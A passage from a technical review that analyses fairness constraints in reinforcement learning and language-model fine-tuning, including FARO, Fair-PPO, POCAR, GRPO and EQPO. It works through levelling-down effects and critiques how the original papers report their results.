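The proof in the appendix starts from the closed-form optimum, where a larger difference in reward between two answers produces a larger difference in their log-odds. The appendix gives no proof of the next step, that a smaller fairness violation in the reward must produce a smaller disparity in the policy. That step is false in general, because the violation and the disparity measure different things.

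A reward model with a larger fairness violation can produce a fairer policy. Suppose human raters in a lending task prefer approval for men and rejection for women, and the reward model scores the preferred decision higher by 1 in both cases. It then ranks the preferred decision first with a probability of 73% for both groups, so its violation is zero. With β = 1 and a reference policy that approves half of each group, the trained policy approves 73% of the men and 27% of the women, a gap of 0.46. If the score difference for women is reduced from 1 to 0.2, the ranking probability falls to 55% for women and stays at 73% for men, so the violation rises to 0.18. But the policy now approves 45% of the women, and the gap shrinks to 0.28.

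This means the proof fails, but not that the theorem is wrong for every pair of rewards trained on the same data. Fairness does transfer exactly if it is measured as in FARO's DPO version, through β·ln(π/π_ref), the reward that the policy implies. At the optimum, the difference in this quantity between two answers equals their difference in reward, so ranking confidence carries over unchanged. This result covers only ranking confidence, so the policy can still approve far fewer women than men even if it ranks answers equally well for both.

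### What the FARO experiments tested

The language-model experiments used three small models and PRISM, a dataset of human comparisons grouped by sociodemographic attributes. The researchers trained each reward model under one of the three constraints, then tested it on two benchmarks. BBQ consists of multiple-choice questions that invite stereotypes. In its ambiguous questions, the text does not give enough information to answer, so the right choice is "unknown", and the bias score measures how far wrong choices follow stereotypes. HolisticBias consists of prompts that mention many kinds of people. For each prompt, the base model wrote ten answers, the reward model picked one, and a separate classifier scored its toxicity relative to the base model's direct answers.

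| Model | Measure | Original model | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | "Counterfactual" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BBQ bias, ambiguous | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Toxicity ratio | 0.712 | 0.462 | 0.193 | 0.356 |
| Phi-3-Mini | BBQ bias, ambiguous | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Phi-3-Mini | Toxicity ratio | 1.007 | 0.947 | 0.925 | 0.995 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | BBQ bias, ambiguous | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |
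| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Toxicity ratio | 0.945 | 0.906 | 0.911 | 0.935 |

Bias on ambiguous questions fell in all nine cases, by more than half in the best one, and accuracy never dropped by more than two percentage points. On questions where the text settles the answer, the bias scores were already small and moved slightly further from zero for Gemma and Qwen. The toxicity ratio also fell everywhere, but only Gemma's fell by much.

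However, the comparison is with the original language model, so some of the improvement may come from training on human preferences rather than from the fairness constraint. Isolating the constraint's effect would require a reward model trained on the same PRISM data without it, which is the comparison the theorem makes. The benchmarks also don't measure what the constraint controls. FARO equalises how confidently the reward model ranks answers for different groups, while BBQ tests for stereotypes about the people in a question.

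The experiments also don't test whether fairness transfers to a policy. On BBQ the reward model chose among the given options, and on HolisticBias it chose among answers written by the unchanged base model. The paper plots accuracy against fairness for different values of β and finds the best trade-offs when β is between 0.03 and 0.1, but it doesn't describe fine-tuning a policy with the fair reward.

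Other papers provide a little evidence on fine-tuned policies. Song (2025), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning and Large Language Models*, fine-tuned the small model Phi-1.5 and found that biases in a reward model can carry over into the policy. *Fairness Constraints as Reliability Guarantees for RLHF Reward Models* instead trained a reward model whose scores reveal as little as possible about sensitive categories. After fine-tuning with PPO, the disparity on a standard dataset of human preferences was smaller.

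## Adding a disparity penalty to the loss

The optimal neural-network policy has no formula, so training improves the policy in small steps along the gradient of J. A fairness penalty affects training through the term it adds to that gradient. For a penalty on the gap between two groups' returns, this term is short, and it shows how training can make one group worse off without helping the other.

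### The gradient of the gap

Let J_A and J_B be the expected returns of groups A and B, and let F be the absolute gap between them, |J_A − J_B|. The slope of an absolute value is +1 or −1, depending on the sign of what is inside, so the penalty subtracts this from the gradient of J:

λ·sign(J_A − J_B)·(∇J_A − ∇J_B)

Here ∇J_A is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that raises A's return fastest. If A has the higher return, the penalty pushes the parameters away from whatever helps A and towards whatever helps B.

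Suppose that utility is the average return of everyone affected, and that n_A and n_B are the groups' shares of the population. With A better off, and leaving out the KL term, the whole gradient becomes

∇J = (n_A − λ)·∇J_A + (n_B + λ)·∇J_B

The penalty lowers the weight on the better-off group's return and raises the weight on the worse-off group's by the same amount. For example, if there are equal numbers of men and women, the men are better off, and λ = 0.3, then men's returns have a weight of 0.2 and women's a weight of 0.8. A gain of 1 unit for women then offsets a loss of up to 4 units for men. If the women overtake the men, the weights swap, which can make training noisy when the groups' returns are nearly equal.

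Policy-gradient methods can estimate these terms with the tools they already use for U. They need a separate advantage for each group's rewards, and then they train on

A_fair = A − λ·sign(J_A − J_B)·(A_A − A_B)

where A_A and A_B are the advantages for the two groups. For instance, a decision that raises men's return by 2 and leaves women's unchanged has an ordinary advantage of 1. At λ = 0.3 its adjusted advantage is 0.4, so training still makes it more probable, though more slowly.

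### When the weight turns negative

At λ = 0.8, the same decision has an adjusted advantage of −0.6. Training now makes the decision less probable, even though it raises men's returns without lowering women's. The weight on men's returns has fallen to −0.3, so lowering them raises J. Women's returns have a weight of 1.3, but training can still lower them. A change that lowers men's returns by 1 unit and women's by 0.2 raises J, because the 0.3 gain from the men's term exceeds the 0.26 loss from the women's term.

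The weight turns negative when λ exceeds the better-off group's share of the population. This threshold is 0.5 for equal groups and 0.1 when the better-off group makes up a tenth of the population. With equal groups and returns of 10 and 6, cutting only the men's return raises J once λ exceeds 0.5, while cutting everyone's return in proportion raises J only when λ exceeds 2, as the earlier halving example showed.

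Squaring the gap reduces this effect. The weight on A is then n_A − 2λ·(J_A − J_B), which is positive once the gap is small enough. With groups of equal size and λ = 1, the weight is negative only when the gap is above 0.25.

If U is the decision-maker's profit, the groups' returns have no positive weight before the penalty is added, and only the profit from serving the better-off group offsets the penalty. In the earlier lending example, the squared penalty subtracts 4λg from the objective for each man approved, where g is the gap in approval rates. At β = 1 and λ = 0.5 this is 0.58, which is less than the profit of 1. At β = 10 and λ = 5 it is about 3.4, so each approved man lowers the objective by 2.4 before the KL term is counted, and only the strong KL term keeps men's approval rate as high as 65%.

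Philosophers and lawyers call this "levelling down", which means reducing inequality by making the better-off worse off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates it with an imaginary lung cancer screening system that misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white patients. The designers can first flag more Black patients as high risk when the system is unsure. This catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms. At some point, flagging more patients would reduce accuracy too much, but a gap remains. The designers can still close it by relabelling some white patients from high risk to low risk. More white patients then go undiagnosed, and no Black patient benefits.

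Equality measures require two rates to match but don't set the level, so a model can satisfy them by lowering one group's rate. A classifier loses the least accuracy when it changes its decisions on the cases it is least sure about, and both groups contain such cases. The most accurate way to reach parity therefore usually raises one group's rate and lowers the other's. The researchers found both changes when they ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Zietlow and colleagues, whose analysis of computer vision they cite, found that most fairness methods narrowed the gap in recall while lowering average recall for every group.

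These experiments used classifiers that make one-off decisions, so they are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

### A floor instead of a gap

A designer who wants to help the worse-off group can set a minimum return for each group. While a group's return is below its minimum, training gives that return extra weight and leaves the other groups' weights unchanged. No weight becomes negative, so the better-off group loses only when helping others uses resources it would otherwise have received.

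*Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) tests such a floor on an agent that moves around a small graph whose nodes belong to different groups. The best unconstrained policy goes to a node of Group 2 and stays there, earning an average reward of at most 0.3. In the fair version, a learner proposes a policy, and a regulator estimates each group's average reward over 500 episodes and responds if a group falls below the floor. As the researchers raised the floor, total reward fell and the groups' rewards converged until they were equal, so a high enough floor can also produce equality. Group 2's reward falls because the agent can be in only one place at a time, and no term in the objective rewards lowering it.

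### Gaps between rates

The penalty used by Xu and colleagues takes one more step, because their long-term benefit rate is a ratio. Write S for a group's total benefits over time, such as approved loans, and D for its total demand, such as applications. By the quotient rule,

∇(S/D) = ∇S/D − S·∇D/D²

Training can therefore raise a group's rate by increasing its benefits or by reducing its demand. If a lender approves 60 of 100 applications, one more approval raises the rate by 0.01, and one fewer application raises it by about 0.006. To estimate all the terms, the algorithm trains one value network for the reward and two for each group, so two groups require five networks.

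With more than two groups, the gap is measured between the best-off and worst-off groups, so the groups in between have no effect on the gradient. Xu and colleagues replace the maximum and minimum with smooth approximations that take every group into account. The smoothed gap is never smaller than the true one and exceeds it by at most 2·ln(M)/κ, where M is the number of groups and κ sets the sharpness. For five groups, the excess is at most 0.16 at κ = 20 but can reach 3.2 at κ = 1, which is more than the largest possible gap between two rates. In their tests with five groups, the disparity was relatively large at κ = 1 and reached the same lower level at 20 and 100, although rewards were less stable at 100.

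Xu and colleagues also tracked how the gap closed in three simulations, which few papers do. In lending, where demand is the number of applicants who would repay, both groups' benefit rates rose. The poorer group's rate rose partly because it got more loans and partly because fewer of its applicants would have repaid, and the second change doesn't make the group better off. In a vaccination task, the worse-off group got more vaccine and the better-off group got less. In a third task, the policy divided inspectors among five sites to find incidents, and the gap closed largely because incidents became more common at the best-served site and rarer at the worst-served one. That policy still missed fewer incidents overall than the three alternatives. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for the level of demand, and they suggest adding terms to control it.

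### Fair-PPO

Fair-PPO, the algorithm of La Malfa and colleagues, adds a disparity penalty directly to PPO's loss. For demographic parity, which they define as equal average rewards for agents with and without a sensitive attribute, the penalty in the final version is

λ·( w_past·|G₁ − G₀| + w_pred·|V₁ − V₀| )

G₁ and G₀ are the two groups' average total rewards in the last episode. V₁ and V₀ are their average predicted future rewards from the current state, according to the value networks that PPO already trains. La Malfa and colleagues added the predictions because they expected past rewards alone to be a poor guide in random environments and early in training.

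As printed, this formula lacks the link to the policy that the gradient above requires. The first term compares rewards that the agents have already collected, which are fixed numbers, so its derivative with respect to the policy's parameters is zero. The second term depends on the trainable parameters that produce the predictions. Its gradient makes the predictions for the two groups more alike, but not necessarily their rewards. Unless the code turns the penalty into a reward or an advantage, its weights can affect behaviour only indirectly, through the value estimates and any parameters they share with the policy.

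The first test was Allelopathic Harvest, a game in which agents move around a grid and plant, ripen and eat berries. Some prefer red berries and others blue, and each side tries to spread its own colour and obstruct the other. Half the agents on each side can move every turn, and the other half only every second turn. Slowness is the sensitive attribute. The researchers trained one policy for the fast agents and another for the slow ones, over 1,000 games of 3,000 steps. They tried 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for each of the two weights, which gives 25 combinations. Setting both weights to 0 gives ordinary PPO.

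In the preprint, the best combinations of weights cut demographic disparity by up to 50–60%, but larger weights did not reliably give fairer policies. The largest reduction came with a weight of 0 on past rewards and 0.25 on predicted rewards. This erratic pattern is unsurprising if the weights have only an indirect effect. Picking the best of 24 penalised policies also makes the method look better than a typical run would.

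### Did disparity fall further than rewards?

The preprint also reports how much reward each group lost relative to PPO. If both groups lose the same percentage of their reward, the absolute gap between them shrinks by that percentage too, so only a larger fall in disparity is evidence of a fairer division. The table lists the four fairest policies for demographic parity. The fourth column, calculated from the two before it, shows the change in the ratio of the slow agents' reward to the fast agents'.

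| Weights (past, predicted) | Fast agents' reward | Slow agents' reward | Slow-to-fast ratio, compared with PPO | Remaining disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.25) | −56% | −53% | 7% higher | 0.23 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | −52% | −50% | 4% higher | 0.26 |
| (1, 1) | −47% | −47% | unchanged | 0.29 |
| (0.25, 0.25) | −45% | −44% | 2% higher | 0.29 |

With both weights at 1, the two groups lost the same share of their reward, so the gap between them should have shrunk by 47%. That implies a disparity of about 0.55 under PPO. From that baseline, disparity fell by 58%, 52%, 47% and 47% in the four policies, while rewards fell by almost as much. A uniform loss of reward would therefore have produced nearly all of the improvement. At best, the ratio of the slow agents' reward to the fast agents' reward rose by 7%, for example from 0.70 to 0.75, while the slow agents lost more than half of their own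 reward.

La Malfa and colleagues note that both groups gave up similar amounts and take this as a sign that Fair-PPO does not disproportionately penalise the fast agents. The same result also means that the slow agents, whom the penalty was meant to help, ended up much worse off.

A normalised measure, such as the gap divided by the average reward, would have revealed this. The final version by La Malfa and colleagues instead defines disparity as the difference between the groups' average rewards, without normalising it. They normalise the two parts of the penalty during training, but this does not affect how they score the finished policies.

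The preprint's results for counterfactual fairness show how misleading the plain difference can be. For this measure, the researchers compared games in which no agent was slow with games in which all of them were. One policy raised rewards by 5% when no agent was slow and by 18% when all were, and its unfairness score was 0.41. Another policy cut rewards by 38% and 42% respectively. This left slow agents relatively further behind, but the policy had a better score of 0.25.

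The final version, which La Malfa and colleagues published in March 2026, adds the Gini index, a measure of inequality that does not change when everyone's reward shrinks by the same percentage. Fair-PPO did not make the Gini index worse, which would also be expected if all agents had lost the same share of their reward. An older algorithm called FEN, in which a controller switches between selfish and fair sub-policies, had the lowest disparity in this game. But its agents ate berries until the supply ran out, and the gap between fast and slow agents was small because hardly any of them had earned anything. FEN's Gini index was much worse than the other algorithms'.

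The fairest Fair-PPO policies spent much of their time ripening bushes, which helps other agents collect berries, while the least fair ones spent more time eating. This suggests that training changed how the agents behaved, even though it did not increase the total harvest.

### The hospital simulation

The final version also tests Fair-PPO on HospitalSim, a simulated hospital that receives 300 patients in a twelve-hour day. One agent assigns patients to six wards, one sends nurses and robots to escort patients with impaired mobility, and one moves spare doctors between wards. The penalty compares the rewards of patients with and without impairments, though the patients are not learning agents. Training lasted 2,000 simulated days, and testing lasted another 500. The comparison includes a second older algorithm, SOTO, which trains one part of the policy on each agent's own reward and another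 on everyone's welfare.

| Algorithm | Patients treated per day | Disparity | Disparity per 100 patients treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 105.92 | 6.83 | 6.4 |
| Fair-PPO (0.25, 0.25) | 105.74 | 6.98 | 6.6 |
| Fair-PPO (0.25, 0.5) | 105.84 | 6.62 | 6.3 |
| Fair-PPO (0.5, 0.25) | 68.69 | 5.31 | 7.7 |
| FEN | 223.17 | 11.76 | 5.3 |
| SOTO | 240.03 | 9.10 | 3.8 |

La Malfa and colleagues conclude that Fair-PPO finds the fairest solutions here. Its fairest policy has 22% less disparity than PPO but treats 35% fewer patients. The last column, which is not in the paper, divides disparity by the number of patients treated. This is only a rough substitute for dividing by average reward, but it reverses the order, with SOTO best and the supposedly fairest policy worst. The policy with weights of 0.25 and 0.5 treated as many patients as PPO with 3% less disparity. It is the only one of the three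 whose lower disparity can't be explained by treating fewer patients, and the reduction is small.

Even that comparison is unreliable. A second table, on disparity among patients of equal priority, lists PPO at 63.85 patients a day instead of 105.92, with no explanation in the main text. If two runs of the same algorithm can differ by 40%, the penalty may not have caused any of the 35% drop. PPO had also barely learned the task. It sent 6% of patients to the best ward and 56% to a wrong one, while SOTO sent 28% to the best ward and treated more than twice as many patients.

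The fairest policy used backup wards for 44% of patients, compared with 38% for PPO, and its patients waited slightly longer for an escort, 4.07 minutes compared with 3.94. The policy with 3% less disparity used backup wards slightly less than PPO and had the same waiting time. These results only partly support the paper's explanation that disparity fell because the policies sent more patients to backup wards, and they don't support its claim that this went along with shorter waits for an escort.

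### One requirement, hard and soft

A fairness penalty can apply to agents' actions instead of their returns. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies* (2021) compares such a penalty with a strict version of the same requirement. In its test game, three pursuers chase an evader and share the reward for a capture. When the pursuers are slow, they learn to take roles that work well for the team. Two of them herd the evader towards the third, which makes most of the captures and so gets most of the credit.

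The researchers measure unfairness by the mutual information between the rewards and the pursuers' identities. This is also a KL divergence, between the actual joint distribution of rewards and identities and the one they would have if they were independent. It is zero when knowing a pursuer's identity doesn't help predict its reward.

The strict version, Fair-E, gives all pursuers the same network parameters, so if two pursuers swap places, they also swap actions. This property is called equivariance, and the proof of fairness relies on it. Because the pursuers are physically identical, the environment responds to the swapped actions in the same way, so each sequence of moves is as likely as its swapped counterpart. If every starting arrangement is also as likely as its swapped version, each pursuer has the same chance of making the capture. The proof fails if some pursuers are faster than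 others, so it would not cover the slow and fast agents in Allelopathic Harvest.

The soft version, Fair-ER, lets each pursuer keep its own network and penalises differences between their actions in the same state. An action is a direction of travel, and the penalty for each pair is

λ·( 1 − cos(d) )

where d is the angle between the two directions. Its gradient is proportional to sin(d), so it pulls the two directions together most strongly when they are at right angles, and not at all when they are exactly opposite. No pursuer's reward appears in this penalty, so it can't put a negative weight on a successful pursuer's return. Its cost comes from suppressing the division of roles.

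The researchers trained the pursuers for 125,000 episodes while lowering their speed from 1.2 to 0.4, against an evader with a fixed speed of 1. They tested the pursuers at each speed over 100 chases with each of five random seeds. Fair-E spread captures far more evenly than unconstrained training did, but its success rate dropped steeply once the pursuers' speed fell below 0.9, because catching a faster evader requires the pursuers to take different roles. Fair-ER lost little or no success down to a speed of 0.8. With λ between 0.1 and 0.5, it kept its success rate up down to a speed of 0.7, with a small loss of fairness. At lower speeds, large values of λ greatly reduced success. In this game, how much fairness reduced success depended on whether the team could succeed without specialising.

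At λ = 1, where the penalty is strong, Fair-ER performed worse than Fair-E, the strict version. This may be because the two train differently. In Fair-E, the pursuers share parameters, so they match by construction and every update can go toward catching the evader. In Fair-ER, the pursuers have separate networks, and part of each update goes toward making them behave alike.

Like an absolute gap in rewards, the mutual information score can improve when the agents do worse. Below a speed of 0.9, it improved even for the unconstrained team, because the pursuers caught the evader less often. The researchers describe this as technically fairer but less desirable, since all the agents "share equitably in failure".

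## Changing the advantages instead of the objective

A policy-gradient update multiplies each action's gradient by its advantage, so a fairness penalty in the objective affects the policy only by changing the advantages. A designer can also change the advantages directly, without changing the objective. Yu and colleagues did this in 2022 with POCAR (Policy Optimization with Constraint Advantage Regularization), a modified PPO.

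Yu and colleagues objected to putting a penalty in the objective because the choice of weight is hard to justify and the learner may exploit the penalty, for example by collecting small, safe rewards without ever achieving the overall goal. They therefore present POCAR as a change to "how-to-optimize" that leaves "what-to-optimize" as it was.

### POCAR's two terms

POCAR needs a disparity Δ_t that the training program can compute before and after every decision, and a tolerance ω. It replaces the ordinary advantage A with

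w·A + λ₁·min(0, ω − Δ_t) + λ₂·min(0, Δ_t − Δ_{t+1})

where w, λ₁ and λ₂ are positive weights and the last term applies only while Δ_t is above ω.

The threshold term, with weight λ₁, lowers the advantage when the disparity is already above the tolerance. The decrease-in-violation term, with weight λ₂, lowers it when the disparity grows further. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05, both weights are 1, and a decision raises the disparity from 0.20 to 0.22. The threshold term then subtracts 0.15 and the decrease-in-violation term subtracts 0.02. The decrease-in-violation term is zero when a decision lowers the disparity, so POCAR never adds a bonus for reducing it. The idea comes from control theory, where engineers show that a system is stable by finding a measure of error that keeps falling until it reaches zero.

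### Three simulations

Yu and colleagues compared POCAR with plain PPO, PPO with a penalty of max(0, Δ_t − ω) in its reward, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which trains under a limit on unfairness.

In the incident-monitoring task, a policy divides six units of attention among several sites. Incidents become rarer at sites that get attention and more common at the others. Δ is the largest difference between sites in the share of incidents discovered. In the lending task, applicants have credit scores from 1 to 7, and Δ is the gap in true positive rates between two groups. In the vaccination task, the policy gives out at most one dose per step for 20 steps in a social network with two communities. Δ is the gap between the communities in doses per new infection.

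| Task | POCAR compared with a penalty in the reward | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents, 5 sites | Same reward, similar fairness | Low reward |
| Incidents, 10 sites | Higher reward and fairer | As fair as POCAR, with higher reward early on |
| Lending | Slightly better | Among the fairest, but made no profit |
| Vaccination | Equally fair, with slightly lower reward | Among the fairest, with the lowest reward |

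POCAR clearly outperformed the reward penalty only in the ten-site task, where there is too little attention to cover all the sites. Plain PPO was the least fair of the PPO variants in the five-site task, and its disparity kept growing in the vaccination task.

Some of the rewards are hard to interpret. CPO did badly with five sites because the reward counted discovered incidents, and CPO pushed the incident rates to zero early on, which left none to discover. Xu and colleagues later reused this task with a reward that only subtracts missed incidents. In lending, plain PPO trained on profit alone but earned less than POCAR, apparently because it made fewer loans. Adding a fairness aim cannot raise the highest possible profit, so plain PPO had probably not found the most profitable policy.

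POCAR trained two to three times as fast as CPO on average, but Yu and colleagues report this only for incident monitoring. The speed comes mostly from PPO. Both fairness terms are simple arithmetic on numbers the simulator already provides, so PPO with a penalty in the reward should train about as fast.

The objection about choosing weights applies to POCAR too. In incident monitoring, Yu and colleagues set the weights to 0.05 for the ordinary advantage, 0.32 for the threshold term and 0.63 for the decrease-in-violation term. In lending they used 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and in vaccination 0.6, 0.15 and 0.25, after rescaling each term to a common range. These weights determine how much reward the agent gives up for fairness, just as λ does in J. They are also harder to interpret, because an advantage has no fixed unit that a lender could convert to dollars.

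Xu and colleagues reran the comparison with their own method, which also trains on a modified advantage but derives it from the gradient of a penalised objective. In lending, their method reached a disparity of 0.02, 87.5% below plain PPO and more than 75% below both POCAR and the reward penalty. In a harder version of the vaccination task, the reward penalty matched their method's disparity of 0.01 but earned much less reward, while POCAR still had a relatively large disparity. Researchers have less reason to tune competing methods well than their own, so the size of these differences is uncertain. However, POCAR's large disparity in vaccination fits a weakness in its formula, which a short calculation shows.

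### The threshold term averages out

The threshold term depends on the disparity before the decision. It is therefore the same for every action the policy could take at that moment, and a penalty that is equal for all actions gives no reason to prefer one of them. In symbols, let c be any number fixed before the action. Its average contribution to the policy gradient is

Σ π(a)·∇ln π(a)·c = c·Σ ∇π(a) = c·∇1 = 0

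because the probabilities always add up to 1. The result holds even though Δ_t depends on the whole history of decisions, since that history is also fixed before the next action.

The earlier lending example shows the cancellation. Its approval rate is 40%, and its advantages are +30 for approving and −20 for rejecting. Each sampled approval changes the log-odds of approval by 0.6 times its advantage, and each rejection changes them by −0.4 times its advantage. The average change is 0.4·(0.6·30) + 0.6·(0.4·20) = 12. If the threshold term subtracts 40 from both advantages, they become −10 and −60, and the average change is still 0.4·(−0.6·10) + 0.6·(0.4·60) = 12.

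The penalty adds noise. It changes the contribution of a sampled approval from 18 to −6 and that of a sampled rejection from 8 to 24, where positive values favour approving. The average stays the same, but the standard deviation triples from 4.9 to 14.7, and a batch that happens to contain mostly approvals will push the policy the wrong way.

PPO's clipping prevents an exact cancellation, because its upper limit applies to actions with a positive advantage and its lower limit to actions with a negative one. A large enough threshold penalty makes every advantage negative, so only the lower limit applies. This changes where an update stops but gives no information about which action is fairer. Many PPO programs also divide the advantages in a batch by their standard deviation. If the threshold term varies a lot between states, it raises that standard deviation and shrinks the influence of the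 other two terms.

The same penalty works when it is part of the reward, because penalties on later disparities then lower the return of the earlier decisions that led to them. POCAR adds the penalty after computing the advantage, and its value network learns only from the task reward, so later disparities never count against earlier decisions.

### What the decrease-in-violation term can do

So almost all of the improvement in fairness comes from the decrease-in-violation term, which does depend on the action. Yu and colleagues tested the two terms only together, so their experiments can't confirm this directly.

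Suppose the lender has had 50 male and 50 female applicants who would repay, and has approved 80% of these men and 60% of these women. Another woman who would repay applies. Rejecting her lowers the women's approval rate to 30 out of 51 and widens the gap by about 0.012, which the term penalises. Approving her narrows the gap and brings no penalty, so the term correctly favours approving her.

If the next applicant is a man who would repay, approving him widens the gap by about 0.004 and is penalised, while rejecting him is not. POCAR can therefore cause levelling down, just as a penalty on the gap can. This happens whenever POCAR's penalty outweighs the advantage of lending to him.

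The term also weakens as records accumulate. With 5,000 such applicants per group, rejecting the woman widens the gap by 0.00012, a hundredth as much as with 50. Rescaling, as in the lending and vaccination experiments, can partly offset this.

The most important limit is that the term accounts for only one step ahead. Yu and colleagues' method is equivalent to giving the policy a second reward for fairness and counting only the part that arrives immediately. This suits lending, where each decision changes the approval record at once, better than vaccination, where a dose prevents infections several steps later. That may be why POCAR did poorly in Xu and colleagues' harder version.

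In lending, the term also needs the repayment outcomes of rejected applicants, which a real bank doesn't have. Valdrighi and colleagues list POCAR among the methods that assume these outcomes are visible during training.

*Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) both raises and lowers the advantage. An action gets a bonus if short-term and long-term fairness both improve and a penalty if both get worse. If they conflict, the advantage stays the same. The method measures long-term fairness by the distance between the two groups' distributions, but compares that distance only between the current step and the next. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) tests its own methods in the same lending simulator and cites a 2023 method that penalises the advantage.

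### Changed advantages imply a changed objective

Changing the advantages generally changes the policy that training produces, so "how to optimise" is not really separate from "what to optimise". Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, show this exactly for language models that earn 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They start from a formula for the advantages and derive the objective that training with it implicitly maximises.

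GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for the same question. Without this division, training maximises ρ, the probability that the model answers a question correctly. With it, and leaving out clipping and the KL term, training maximises 2·arcsin(√ρ). The slope of this function is 1/√(ρ(1−ρ)), which is 2 at ρ = 0.5 and about 10 at ρ = 0.01. A small gain on a question that the model gets right 1% of the time therefore counts about five times as much as the same gain on one that it gets right half the time. The same is true of a question that it gets right 99% of the time. Standard GRPO therefore weights questions unequally, and if some groups' questions are harder than others', it weights the groups unequally too.

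### Penalties that cancel in GRPO

GRPO presents a further obstacle to group fairness. Suppose a medical model that diagnoses patients from scans is less accurate for women. A designer might subtract a penalty from the reward for every answer about a female patient, hoping to improve accuracy on those cases. But all the answers to one prompt are about the same patient, so they get the same penalty.

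In the earlier example, four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, so their advantages before scaling are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. With a penalty of 0.3, the scores are 0.7, 0.7, −0.3 and −0.3, the average is 0.2, and the advantages are exactly the same. The standard deviation doesn't change either. In general,

(r_i − λc) − average(r_j − λc) = r_i − average(r_j)

so neither λ nor c has any effect. POCAR's threshold term cancels only on average over many samples, but here the penalty cancels in every batch.

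GRPO can also remove useful information. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) train language models to produce outcomes in stated proportions. When they asked a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to flip a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 68%. The obvious reward scores a whole group of answers by how closely its proportions match the target. Every answer in the group then has the same score, so GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero.

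They first tried splitting 256 answers into four subgroups of 64 and comparing the subgroups' scores. Training this way did not reduce the error, partly because even a perfect sampler rarely matches the target exactly in 64 draws. For some targets, a model that never produces the rare outcomes gets a better average score than a perfect one.

Their solution gives each answer its own reward, based on how common its outcome is among the other answers:

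A_i = 2·(target share of the outcome − its share among the other answers)

Suppose a prompt asks for a story about a doctor and the target is half women and half men. Of eight answers, six are about men and two are about women. For a story about a man, five of the other seven are also about men, so the reward is 2·(0.5 − 0.71) = −0.43. For a story about a woman, it is 2·(0.5 − 0.14) = +0.71. Subtracting the average reward gives advantages of −0.29 and +0.86, so training makes stories about women more likely.

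Before GRPO subtracts the group mean, this follows, on average, the gradient of the squared distance between the model's proportions and the target's. Subtracting the mean slightly favours fewer different outcomes, which shifts the best policy by at most 0.016 in total variation distance with 64 answers per prompt. After training, the probability of heads in the coin example fell from 68% to 4%, which is still eight times the target.

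Another option is to change the baseline that GRPO subtracts from each reward. *HoloFair* (2026), a method for image generators, normalises rewards with a running mean and standard deviation for each prompt, and keeps a KL penalty towards the original model. Because the running mean includes earlier batches, a score shared by all the current images doesn't cancel completely. If these images are more balanced than usual, they can all have a positive advantage.

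These remedies work when the unfairness lies in the mix of answers to one prompt, but they don't help the medical model, where the disparity is between patients who each have their own correct diagnosis. For that model, the designer can multiply all the advantages for a prompt by a weight. The weight doesn't cancel because it is applied after the average has been subtracted.

### How EQPO weights patients

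Dai, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *EQPO*, a paper they revised in 2026, use such weights to train medical models that read scans and explain their diagnoses. EQPO stands for Equitable Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model writes ten answers to each question and earns 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. EQPO computes the usual GRPO advantages and then divides them by

T = √N · r̄

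where N is the number of cases from the patient's demographic group and r̄ is the group's average reward. It also divides by the same quantity for the whole dataset that the scan came from. Finally, it divides everything by the standard deviation of the batch, so that the overall size of the update stays about the same.

For example, take a dataset with 100 men, for whom the model is right 80% of the time, and 25 women, for whom it is right 40% of the time. T is 10·0.8 = 8 for the men and 5·0.4 = 2 for the women, so each woman's case has four times the weight of a man's. The two groups therefore have the same total weight, since 100/8 and 25/2 are both 12.5. Under GRPO, the men's cases would have 80% of the total weight.

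The weights adjust during training. If the model improves for women, their average reward r̄ rises and their weight falls. In Thrampoulidis and colleagues' terms, this is also a change of objective. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, dividing a group's update by its average reward is the same as maximising the logarithm of that average, because the slope of ln(r̄) is 1/r̄.

The weights can't help with questions that the model always gets wrong. Dai and colleagues point out that the model learns nothing under GRPO from a question when all ten answers get the same reward, and that the hardest minority cases therefore contribute nothing to training. EQPO has the same problem because the advantages for those questions are zero, and multiplying them by a weight doesn't change that.

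### When group labels are missing

Medical records often lack demographic labels. When they do, EQPO forms its own groups within each dataset by k-means clustering. It describes each case by the list of rewards for its ten answers, so the clusters are meant to reflect how hard the cases are for the model. A small cluster with low rewards gets a high weight.

The order of the answers is arbitrary, so these lists of rewards are a noisy measure of difficulty. If the model gets the first five of ten answers right on one question and the last five right on another, the questions are equally hard, but their lists differ in all ten places. Each list differs in only five places from the list for a question with ten correct answers. Sorting the rewards first, or clustering on the number of correct answers, would avoid this.

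Dai and colleagues compared the clusters with the hidden labels. The adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for random grouping and 1 for a perfect match, was 0.109. The match was weak overall but visible in some datasets. In a set of mammograms, patients over 75 made up 33% of one cluster and 3% of the other.

The weights also differed greatly between clusters. In a set of skin images, the average weight was 2.113 for a cluster of mostly older patients and 0.001 for the other. In a batch of 512 questions, differences in cluster size can explain a factor of at most about 23, so most of this ratio has to come from differences in average reward. Training practically ignored the cases that the model already handled well. Without labels, EQPO is mainly a method for concentrating on hard cases, and it improves fairness between demographic groups only to the extent that the hard cases are concentrated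 in some of them.

### From 1% to 9% of the update

Dai and colleagues illustrate the effect of group size with a majority that has 100 times as many cases as the minority. Suppose the model is equally accurate for both. Under GRPO every case counts the same, so the minority's share of the update is

1 / (1 + 100) = 0.99%

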